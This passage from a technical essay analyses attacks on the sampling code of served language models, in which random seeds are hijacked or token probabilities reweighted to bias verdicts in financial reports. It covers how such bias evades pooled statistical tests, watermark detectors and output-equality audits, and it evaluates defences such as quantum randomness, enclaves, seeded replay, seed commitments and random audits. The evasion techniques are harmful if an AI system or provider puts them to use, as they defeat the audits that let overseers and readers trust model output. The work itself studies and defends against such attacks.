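An adversary may want to influence which issuers receive positive verdicts without increasing the total. Suppose a provider writes reports on 1,000 issuers, and each issuer would receive "positive" with probability 0.20 under honest sampling. The adversary raises this probability to 0.50 for 100 favoured issuers and lowers it to 0.167 for the other 900. On average, 50 favoured and 150 other issuers receive "positive", so the total is still 200.

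A pooled test detects no bias because the overall share of "positive" hasn't changed. The adversary could produce this result by reordering the generator's random numbers, giving favoured issuers more of the values above 0.80 and the others more of the rest. Every number would still come from the original generator, so a test of the whole set of numbers would also pass. A watermark detector would still count the normal number of green tokens, as long as the reordering doesn't depend on the watermark key.

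(An adversary who kept the total at exactly 200 every time would leave a different trace. Honest totals vary by about 13 from one set of 1,000 reports to the next, so a long series without any variation would look suspicious.)

A tester who already suspects the 100 favoured issuers can detect the bias with one report on each. About 50 of the verdicts will be positive, whereas an unbiased model would give about 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If the tester doesn't know which issuers to suspect, one report per issuer cannot reveal the bias, however many issuers are covered, because each issuer contributes only a single yes or no and the total number of positive verdicts is as expected.

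The tester can solve this problem by collecting several reports per issuer, counting each issuer's positive verdicts, and checking whether the counts vary more than chance allows. With four reports per issuer, the variance of the counts should be 0.64, but the attack raises it to 0.76. Across 1,000 issuers that difference is about 4 standard deviations, so the tester can detect the favouritism from 4,000 reports without any prior suspicion. Real issuers differ in how likely they are to get a positive verdict without the attack, so the tester would have to compare each issuer's result with the value a trusted model gives for that issuer.

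An adversary can evade even this test by manipulating only one report per issuer, or only the reports that a particular client requests. Repeated requests about the same company are easy to recognise.

### Testing a served model from outside

Researchers have developed general tests for whether a service runs the model it advertises. They are usually meant to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper version, such as a quantized one, which stores its weights with less precision. These tests compare whole output distributions, so in principle they can also reveal a manipulated sampler.

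Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy and collect about ten answers per prompt from each. They compare how often answers match, token by token, within each group and between the groups. In the running example, two honest one-word answers match with probability 0.38. When the weight of "positive" is doubled, two answers from the service match with probability 0.347, and an answer from the service matches an honest one with probability 0.35. The test statistic is 0.38 + 0.347 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.027. It would be zero if the two distributions were equal.

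One experiment used 25 prompts with answers of up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt and a 5 percent false alarm rate, an output test had a median power (probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent against quantization or a green-list watermark. It also detected a single round of fine-tuning more than half the time.

The test detects watermarks, so comparing a watermarked service with an ordinary copy of the model could give a positive result because of the watermark alone, and the tester couldn't tell this from an attack. The reference copy has to carry the same watermark, ideally with the same key, but providers keep their keys secret.

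Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also miss a change in which words occur together, because it compares the token at each position separately. Suppose half of all reports say "strong" and later "positive", while the other half say "weak" and later "negative". If an adversary swaps "positive" and "negative", every position still has the same word frequencies, so the statistic is zero.

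The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service. A trusted copy of the model produces many answers to the same prompt, about 100 according to Karvonen and colleagues. The test scores each answer by how far down the model's likelihood ranking its tokens fall, then finds the percentile of the service's answer among the trusted answers. In the running example, "stable" gets a random percentile between 0 and 50, "negative" one between 50 and 80, and "positive" one between 80 and 100. Over many prompts, an honest service's percentiles are spread evenly. If the attack doubles the weight of "positive", a third of the percentiles lie above 80 instead of a fifth.

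This approach works with ordinary user questions, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and answer it honestly. Zhu and colleagues also consider a provider that uses a different model for only some prompts, and they report better detection than the test of Gao and colleagues when requests are limited. Favouritism between issuers is harder to detect with this approach. If all issuers have the same honest probabilities, the favoured and disfavoured percentiles cancel when the test pools them. The test of Gao and colleagues can detect this favouritism because it compares answers separately for each prompt.

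Both tests have trouble detecting a single changed word in a long text. Zhu and colleagues' score is the average logarithm of the token ranks, so replacing the most likely word with the third most likely in a 500-token report changes it by only ln 3 / 500 ≈ 0.002. The general tests can therefore supplement a direct count of verdicts but not replace it.

### Cheaper tests look at the model, not the draw

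Newer tests need much less text. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), one run of Gao and colleagues' test takes about 29,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, while tracking the probabilities a service reports takes 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens.

Many services don't report probabilities. To detect changes in their models, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which the model's two top tokens are almost tied. Near a temperature of zero, a small change in either token's score then greatly changes how often each is sampled. If the two scores are equal, raising one by 0.01 at T = 0.01 changes the odds from 1:1 to 2.7:1. If one token leads by 0.5, the same change has no visible effect, because the leader is still sampled practically every time.

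One paper's method sends each random prompt three times and keeps the prompts that give different answers. In tests on 131 services, finding enough of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services. The paper reports that the method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable tests that use only the output.

These savings come from examining the model's scores, which a sampler attack does not change. Replacing the random numbers has no effect at temperature zero. Reweighting could change the output there when a target word is nearly tied for the highest score, but malicious code could switch itself off at that temperature. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could evade detection in the same way, by running the correct model only at temperature zero.

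If a service reports word probabilities, a tester can check the sampler more directly by comparing them with the words that appear, without a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the service gives "positive" a probability of 0.20 in each of 100 reports. About 20 of the reports should contain the word, and 33 would be more than 3 standard deviations too many. The check fails if the compromised code also alters the reported probabilities.

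An adversary who knows which statistic a tester uses can often keep that statistic in its normal range. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They adjusted the temperature until the average surprise matched that of the original model, and a detector based on that average then did barely better than guessing.

Detecting a difference in a model's output distribution doesn't prove an attack. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 produced different distributions from the published weights. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would affect the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes undisclosed changes as pervasive. A manipulated sampler could explain a difference, but quantization or an incorrect setting would usually be more likely.

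### A sampling fault that lasted for weeks

A sampling error in a large service can go undetected for weeks, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues, citing the company's own report, write that the error systematically kept the most likely tokens from being selected. Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

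Chauvin and colleagues write that Anthropic's infrastructure faults that year affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. That figure may not describe the sampling error, because the faults also included requests sent to wrongly configured servers.

By the formula for large samples, a service of this size produced far more than enough text to reveal the error. A test that compared chosen tokens with the model's probabilities would have found it quickly, since tokens that should have been the most common were missing. The delay is therefore better evidence of which tests a company runs than of what tests can detect. A deliberate attack could be harder to notice, because this fault produced foreign characters and broken code that users could complain about, while a report that says "positive" instead of "stable" looks normal.

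## Checking the draw and securing the randomness

A provider can make its sampler's random numbers unpredictable, protect the code that uses them, or recompute individual draws and compare the results. It then doesn't have to infer from thousands of finished texts whether the sampler works correctly. Each measure works against only some of an adversary's powers.

| Power | What removes or exposes it | What doesn't help |
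|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random stream | a secret random seed with a cryptographic generator, or a quantum generator | a good generator with a default seed |
| Selecting seeds | fixing the seed before the request arrives and limiting retries | a better generator |
| Setting the stream | protecting the sampler's code; recomputing the draw | a better generator whose output passes through the adversary's code |
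| Reweighting probabilities | protecting the sampler's code; recomputing the draw | any generator |
| Choosing the watermark key | a key that depends on random numbers from several parties | inspecting the finished key |

All three 2026 preprints recommend quantum random number generators, and two claim that using one stops the attack by itself. Their experiments don't support that claim for an adversary whose code runs inside the sampler.

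### Quantum numbers against forced tokens

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* reports that the attack forced its chosen tokens in 100 of 100 trials with the ordinary generator and in 0 of 100 with quantum numbers. But the attack discards the generator's output and computes u* from the token probabilities, so it shouldn't matter whether that output came from a Mersenne Twister or a quantum device.

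The set-up suggests a different explanation for the result. The attack altered the function that generates uniform random numbers, but the defended sampler probably bypassed that function because it read its numbers from a file of 50 million values that the quantum device had produced earlier. If so, Mersenne Twister numbers in the same file should have stopped the attack equally well. The researchers report neither this comparison nor a trial in which the attack altered the code that reads the file.

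The file also breaks the assumption in the preprint's security proof that the adversary's knowledge is fixed before the device makes its measurement. Here the device made its measurements in advance, so any program that can read the file can look up the numbers before they are used.

The preprint puts the attack's remaining success rate at about 1 in 50,257, where 50,257 is the vocabulary size. According to its own proof, however, an adversary who can't control the draw still gets the target as often as the model would normally produce it, which is 20 percent of the time for "positive". Zero successes in 100 trials is consistent with payloads that the model rarely writes by itself.

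The reported median time per token rose by only 0.6 percent, but the 95th percentile rose by 59 percent, to 21.3 milliseconds. These figures are for one random number per token. Gumbel-max sampling uses one for each vocabulary entry, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 it would exhaust the 50 million numbers after about 1,560 tokens, or three answers of 500 tokens. The device's 600 million bits a second would supply enough 64-bit numbers for only about 290 tokens a second. A busy server would do better to take a short seed from the device and expand it with a cryptographic generator.

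A cryptographic generator with a secret random seed already stops anyone who only observes the output. *Seed Hijacking* rejects this defence because an adversary can replace the function that calls the generator. That objection is correct, but it also applies to quantum random numbers. The researchers reply that tampering with the quantum device requires access to the hardware or its driver, but an adversary can leave the device alone and change the code that runs between the device and the choice of word.

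### Quantum numbers against reweighting

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* tested quantum random numbers against the aware attack on Qwen2 with the green-list watermark. They lowered the z-score from 55.61 to 21.65, close to the honest 22.67. The target rate fell from 0.615 to 0.370, but the rate in clean text was 0.221, so 38 percent of the attack's increase remained. At these rates, 2,000 tokens would include 740 target words, compared with 442 in clean text.

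The researchers attribute the remaining excess to the natural frequency of financial vocabulary. But the clean rate of 0.221 already measures that frequency. Ordinary reweighting explains the excess better. At the stated settings of b = 10 and a = 0.3, a blind attack raises the probability of the target set to 0.739 when it is active, which gives an average of

0.3 × 0.739 + 0.7 × 0.221 = 0.376.

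The measured rate of 0.370 is almost exactly what a blind attack would produce if the quantum numbers had no effect on it. The preprint concedes that the reweighting code can still run and claims only that the adversary can no longer match it to the green lists.

Even that claim has a problem, because an adversary who knows the watermark key can compute the lists no matter which generator the sampler uses. If the quantum numbers had changed the lists, the detector couldn't have recomputed them, and the z-score would have been near zero instead of 21.65.

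The comparison may not isolate the effect of the generator. As calculated earlier, the undefended scores are too high for b = 10 and a = 0.3, while the defended ones are possible at those settings. The researchers may therefore have used a stronger attack in the undefended test than in the defended one. They also claim that quantum random numbers stop the blind attack, but report no test of that claim.

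### The finance test and its missing condition

Yao and colleagues combined a quantum random number generator with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a processor. The enclave isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement identifying the code it has loaded.

| Generator | Enclave | Target rate | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0.552 | 28.5 |
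| Cryptographic | no | 0.519 | 18.3 |
| Quantum | no | about 35% reduction | not reported |
| Quantum | yes | 0.239 | −0.95 |
| Ordinary or cryptographic | yes | not reported | not reported |

The result for the quantum generator without an enclave appears only in a sentence. If the 35 percent refers to the whole target rate, that rate was about 0.36. If it refers to the excess over 0.239, the rate was about 0.44. Either way, a large part of the attack's gain over 0.239 remained because, according to Yao and colleagues, the biased sampler could still run.

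Testing an ordinary generator inside an enclave would have shown whether the quantum device contributed anything. If the enclave admits only approved sampling code, the reweighting code can't run there, and the target rate should return to normal with any generator. Yao and colleagues also attribute the cryptographic generator's failure to the adversary's control of the surrounding code. They describe what an enclave would block in a proper deployment, but don't name the enclave hardware they used.

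Unpredictable numbers protect against someone who wants to know the next draw, but not against code that overrides the draw or changes the probabilities. Preventing that depends on the integrity of the code that handles the draw and the probabilities.

### A watermark key has to be reproducible

The z-score of −0.95 in the finance test means the watermark was gone. Yao and colleagues write that their defence replaces the key behind the green lists with fresh quantum randomness, so the adversary can't prepare target words in advance. The detector can't recompute these lists either, so the text scores like any unwatermarked text, and about one in six of those scores below −0.95.

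A practical option is for the provider to generate a key once from true randomness and keep it secret. Nobody can predict such a key, and the detector can use it for as long as the provider keeps it. If the provider instead recorded the random lists for every text, anyone who wanted to check a paragraph found online would need the right record.

Fresh lists wouldn't stop the adversary anyway. A blind attack doesn't use them. In an aware attack, malicious code inside the engine can read the current green list from memory, because the watermarking code needs that list to add the bonus.

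### What an enclave protects

An enclave proves which code is running but can't show that the code is free of attacks. If a supplier's library already contains the attack when the provider builds its software, the enclave will run that software and report its correct fingerprint. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* concedes that signing software has the same limitation when a back door was inserted before the build. Someone therefore has to review the approved version. This is feasible for the sampler, whose core logic Karvonen and colleagues put at a few dozen lines, but malicious code in another library could also alter the draw.

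Enclosing only the sampler is not enough, because the adversary can add ln b to the scores of the target words before the sampler receives them, which amounts to the same reweighting. The protected area has to include everything from the model's computation to the finished text, including the graphics processor. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20 percent for running a model this way on Nvidia's H100. It adds that only certain Nvidia products offer the feature, so providers that use other chips would have to redesign their systems.

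Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical access. In 2025, academic teams defeated the isolation of Intel and AMD enclaves with inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory chips. Some teams extracted the keys used to sign statements about which code an enclave has loaded. With those keys, an attacker could vouch for code that isn't running in an enclave. A remote software supplier normally can't install such a device, but the provider and its data-centre staff can. Enclaves are therefore better evidence against tampering by a compromised library than against tampering by the company that owns the servers.

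### Replaying a draw from its seed

Seeded replay takes a different approach and checks what the sampler did. Karvonen and colleagues call their version Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference. It works in five steps:

1. The provider states the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed, and generates an answer.
2. A verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. This gives the scores for every position in a single pass, often at three to five times the speed of generation.
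3. The verifier recomputes the Gumbel noise from the seed and adds it to the scores.
4. At each position, the verifier subtracts the noisy score of the provider's token from the highest noisy score. The gap is zero if both arrive at the same token.
5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the noisy scores were −0.74 for "stable", −0.17 for "negative" and −0.77 for "positive". If the provider reports "negative", the gap is zero. If it reports "positive", the gap is 0.60, which is hard to attribute to rounding. A token that truncation should have removed gets an infinite gap, which the method caps at a fixed maximum.

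The check is strict because the seed leaves the provider little freedom. Honest runs differed on fewer than 2 percent of tokens, and those tokens typically had only two or three candidates. A test of word frequencies, by contrast, accepts any of the many texts a model might plausibly write.

A similar check exists for inverse-transform sampling. The verifier recomputes u and measures how well it fits the reported word's interval, with some allowance for rounding. With u = 0.55, "stable" fits, but "positive" begins at 0.80, too far away for rounding to explain. A verifier with the original seed can therefore detect the attack in *Seed Hijacking*, which the paper describes as leaving no detectable trace.

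Replay also detects reweighting. With b = 2, the attack adds 0.69 to the noisy score of "positive", which changes the verdict in about 13 of 100 reports. Suppose rounding causes another 2 mismatches per 100. By the large-sample formula used earlier, a tester needs about 25 reports to detect the reweighting, compared with 95 when counting verdicts, and doesn't have to know which word the adversary prefers. Replay also detects favouritism that leaves the total unchanged. In the example with 1,000 issuers, the adversary has to change at least 60 verdicts to favour 100 issuers, which would add 60 mismatches to the roughly 20 from rounding.

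### What the replay experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each configuration. They ran the models on different graphics processors and then deliberately introduced faults.

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the method detected an incorrect seed within 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results with less precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Another fault resembled an attack that acts rarely. At 1 percent of steps, the sampler ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random among the most likely tokens, using the top 2 in one version and the top 32 in the other. The method detected both versions for Llama 3.1 8B from moderate amounts of text.

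The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was harder to check. When the researchers pooled honest runs from different graphics processors, the averaged gap could no longer distinguish those runs from the two-token version of the fault, or from runs at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored performance. When both sides used the same hardware and software, the method detected even these small faults within a few thousand tokens.

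The size of the gap can help reveal a single changed verdict when the number of mismatches can't. A 500-token report may contain up to 10 honest mismatches, so an eleventh doesn't prove tampering. When an adversary forces "positive" at its normal probability of 0.20, the word would have been chosen anyway in one case out of five. In the other cases, half the gaps exceed 1.8. Forcing a word with a probability of one in a million typically leaves a gap of about 14. A verifier can also check only the outlook word in each report.

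A verifier that loads the same compromised library as the provider will reproduce the bias and find a perfect match. An independent engine avoids this but may round differently. On the Qwen3 model, honest runs using Hugging Face's software produced gaps about as large as those from a real loss of precision, and Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main comparison.

The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only for open models, and the provider or a trusted auditor has to check closed ones. If the text carries a green-list watermark, the verifier also needs the watermark key, because the watermark's bonus changes the scores. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

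### Why activation fingerprints can't check the draw

Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values (activations) instead of its tokens. The provider compresses the activations at each position into a few numbers, and the verifier does the same with the activations it computes itself. This method detects a coarsely quantized model from as few as two tokens and needs no shared seed.

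Activation fingerprints can't detect a manipulated sampler. Suppose an adversary forces the word "positive" and then lets the genuine model continue. The model computes its activations on text that contains "positive", and the verifier gets the same activations when it runs the model on that text. A provider could write the whole report by hand, run the model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. The fingerprints prove that the model processed the text, not that the text was honestly drawn from the model's probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods where the highest confidence is needed.

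### Committing to a seed before revealing it

A verifier needs to know the seed, but anyone who knows it too early can predict or select the output. A provider could also generate eight reports, keep the one it likes and disclose the seed that produced it, and a replay with that seed would still match the report.

The solution is to fix the seed first and reveal it later. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The provider combines a secret number with some random padding, puts both through a hash function and publishes the result. Nobody can read the secret from the hash, and the provider can't later claim a different secret. Guo and colleagues use commitments for the model and its scores. For seeds, the procedure could look like this:

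1. The provider draws a secret at random and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The user sends the prompt together with a random number of their own.
3. The provider hashes the secret, the user's number and a request number to obtain the seed.
4. The provider generates the answer and then reveals the secret.
5. The verifier checks the commitment, recomputes the seed and replays the answer.

The seed must depend on both the provider's secret and the user's number. If it depended only on the secret, a provider that expected a particular request could privately try secrets until one gave "positive". If it depended only on the user's number, a user with a copy of an open model could do the same with numbers. When the seed depends on both, neither side knows it before its own contribution is fixed.

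A provider that dislikes a result could report a technical failure and try again with a new seed. To prevent this, a failed request should keep its seed, so that repeating it gives the same draw. When a user asks for a different answer, the request number changes, and the provider can attach that number to the answer. A reader would then see, for example, that a published report was the eighth attempt. The number won't reveal repeated attempts by a user who opens a new account or slightly rewords the prompt each time.

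The same idea prevents the provider from searching through thousands of watermark keys for a favourable one. The provider commits to a secret share, an outside party then publishes a random number, and the provider hashes the two into the key. Because the provider has to commit before it knows the outside number, it can't pick a share that produces a key it wants. The key stays secret as long as the provider reveals its share only to an auditor.

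Neither procedure needs a quantum device. An ordinary cryptographic source can supply the secret, and the commitment prevents a later change whatever the source.

### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can replay a random sample of answers instead of every one. If an adversary manipulates one request in 1,000, a random sample of about 3,000 requests has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one manipulated answer. If the test is imperfect, the auditor also has to distinguish that answer from the honest mismatches, which is easier when the gap is large.

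Guo and colleagues built IMMACULATE on this principle to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. An auditor sends questions that look like any other user's, then reveals their identity after receiving an answer and demands a proof. The provider has already committed to the full-precision model and to the scores behind the answer. It must prove how far those scores are from the ones the full-precision model would give. The proof covers only this distance, so the model stays confidential.

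In their example, the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and the test catches only 1 percent of the cheating answers it examines. About 3,000 audits still give a 95 percent chance of catching the provider at least once. Recording and committing to the scores reduced the server's throughput by 1 percent or less in their tests. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary generation, which is practical only because few requests need one.

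The proofs in these tests came from a protected area of an Intel processor, so the system still relied on trusted hardware, though it didn't need enclaves on graphics processors. Purely mathematical proofs are still far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, after 23 days of preparation.

IMMACULATE, as described, would miss an adversary who controls the random draw. The proof has to show that each token follows from the committed scores and some random input, but the commitments don't cover that input. If the provider can choose it afterwards, it can output "positive" in every report while keeping the scores honest. Adding a commitment to the seed would close this gap.

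The auditor's own questions also can't reveal an attack that acts only on reports for one client. Re-running a random sample of real requests, as Rinberg and colleagues' system does, avoids this problem. However, their guarantees assume a tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed, and a private selection of requests that the adversary can't influence. The bound is stronger if the seed is drawn securely and kept from the adversary's outside accomplice.

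### What marking rules require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make the output machine-readably marked and detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. The article leaves the technique open, so a provider can also use signed metadata or other methods, although Yao and colleagues write that it mandates watermarking.

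A verified watermark is evidence that a text came from a system with the right key. It doesn't show that the sampler followed the model's probabilities, that nobody selected the text from several versions, or that the outlook for the issuer is correct. Article 50 doesn't require any of this, so a provider with a compromised sampler could comply with the marking duty and still publish biased reports.

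Yao and colleagues argue that European, American and Singaporean rules for financial AI all wrongly assume that manipulation leaves traces in the output. This argument is overstated, because a sustained bias does leave traces if there is enough text. According to the preprint, the American guidance also requires independent validation of models, which could include their samplers.

### Four proposals for regulators

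An independent audit of the sampling code and its supply chain is the proposal that best fits the threat. Yao and colleagues model it on SOC 2 Type II, an existing type of audit that covers a service provider's controls over a period of time. The auditor would check where the seeds come from and whether anything outside the approved code can influence them. The audit is useful between visits only if an enclave or regular seeded replay ties the audited code to the code that actually runs.

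They also want audit standards to state that a watermark shows where a text came from, not whether its content is sound, and that tests of the output can't guarantee that the sampler is unbiased. Adding these statements would take little effort, and the evidence supports them. Testing the output is still worthwhile, since even a word count can expose a sustained bias.

The main proposal is to require certified quantum random number generators and enclaves for high-risk financial AI. The evidence is weakest for the quantum part, because the finance experiment never tested an enclave without a quantum generator. The standard cited for certification, SP 800-90B from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies to sources of randomness in general and doesn't require a quantum one. It also doesn't cover what the sampler does with the numbers.

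Their examples also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which includes judging the creditworthiness of individuals but not rating companies' bonds or giving investment advice. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month.

Yao and colleagues put the cost of the defence at about a thousandth of the possible loss, comparing $5,000 for a single quantum device with a $5 million loss from one manipulated rating. In this comparison, they treat the attack as certain to happen without the device and certain to fail with it. A provider that bought one device for each of its 1,000 servers would pay $10 million at their upper estimate of $10,000 per device over its lifetime, before the cost of enclaves.

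Their remaining proposal would attach a certificate to every AI-generated report, with details of the random source and a cryptographic hash that links the text to its "seed sequence". A hash computed after generation would prove little, because an adversary could select a report and then hash the numbers behind it. Requiring a seed sequence also conflicts with the demand for quantum numbers, which have no seed. Without a seed, the provider would have to store 16 million numbers, or about 64 megabytes, to replay a 500-token answer made with Gumbel-max sampling. With a committed seed, it would store only 32 bytes, and the certificate would give a verifier something to check.
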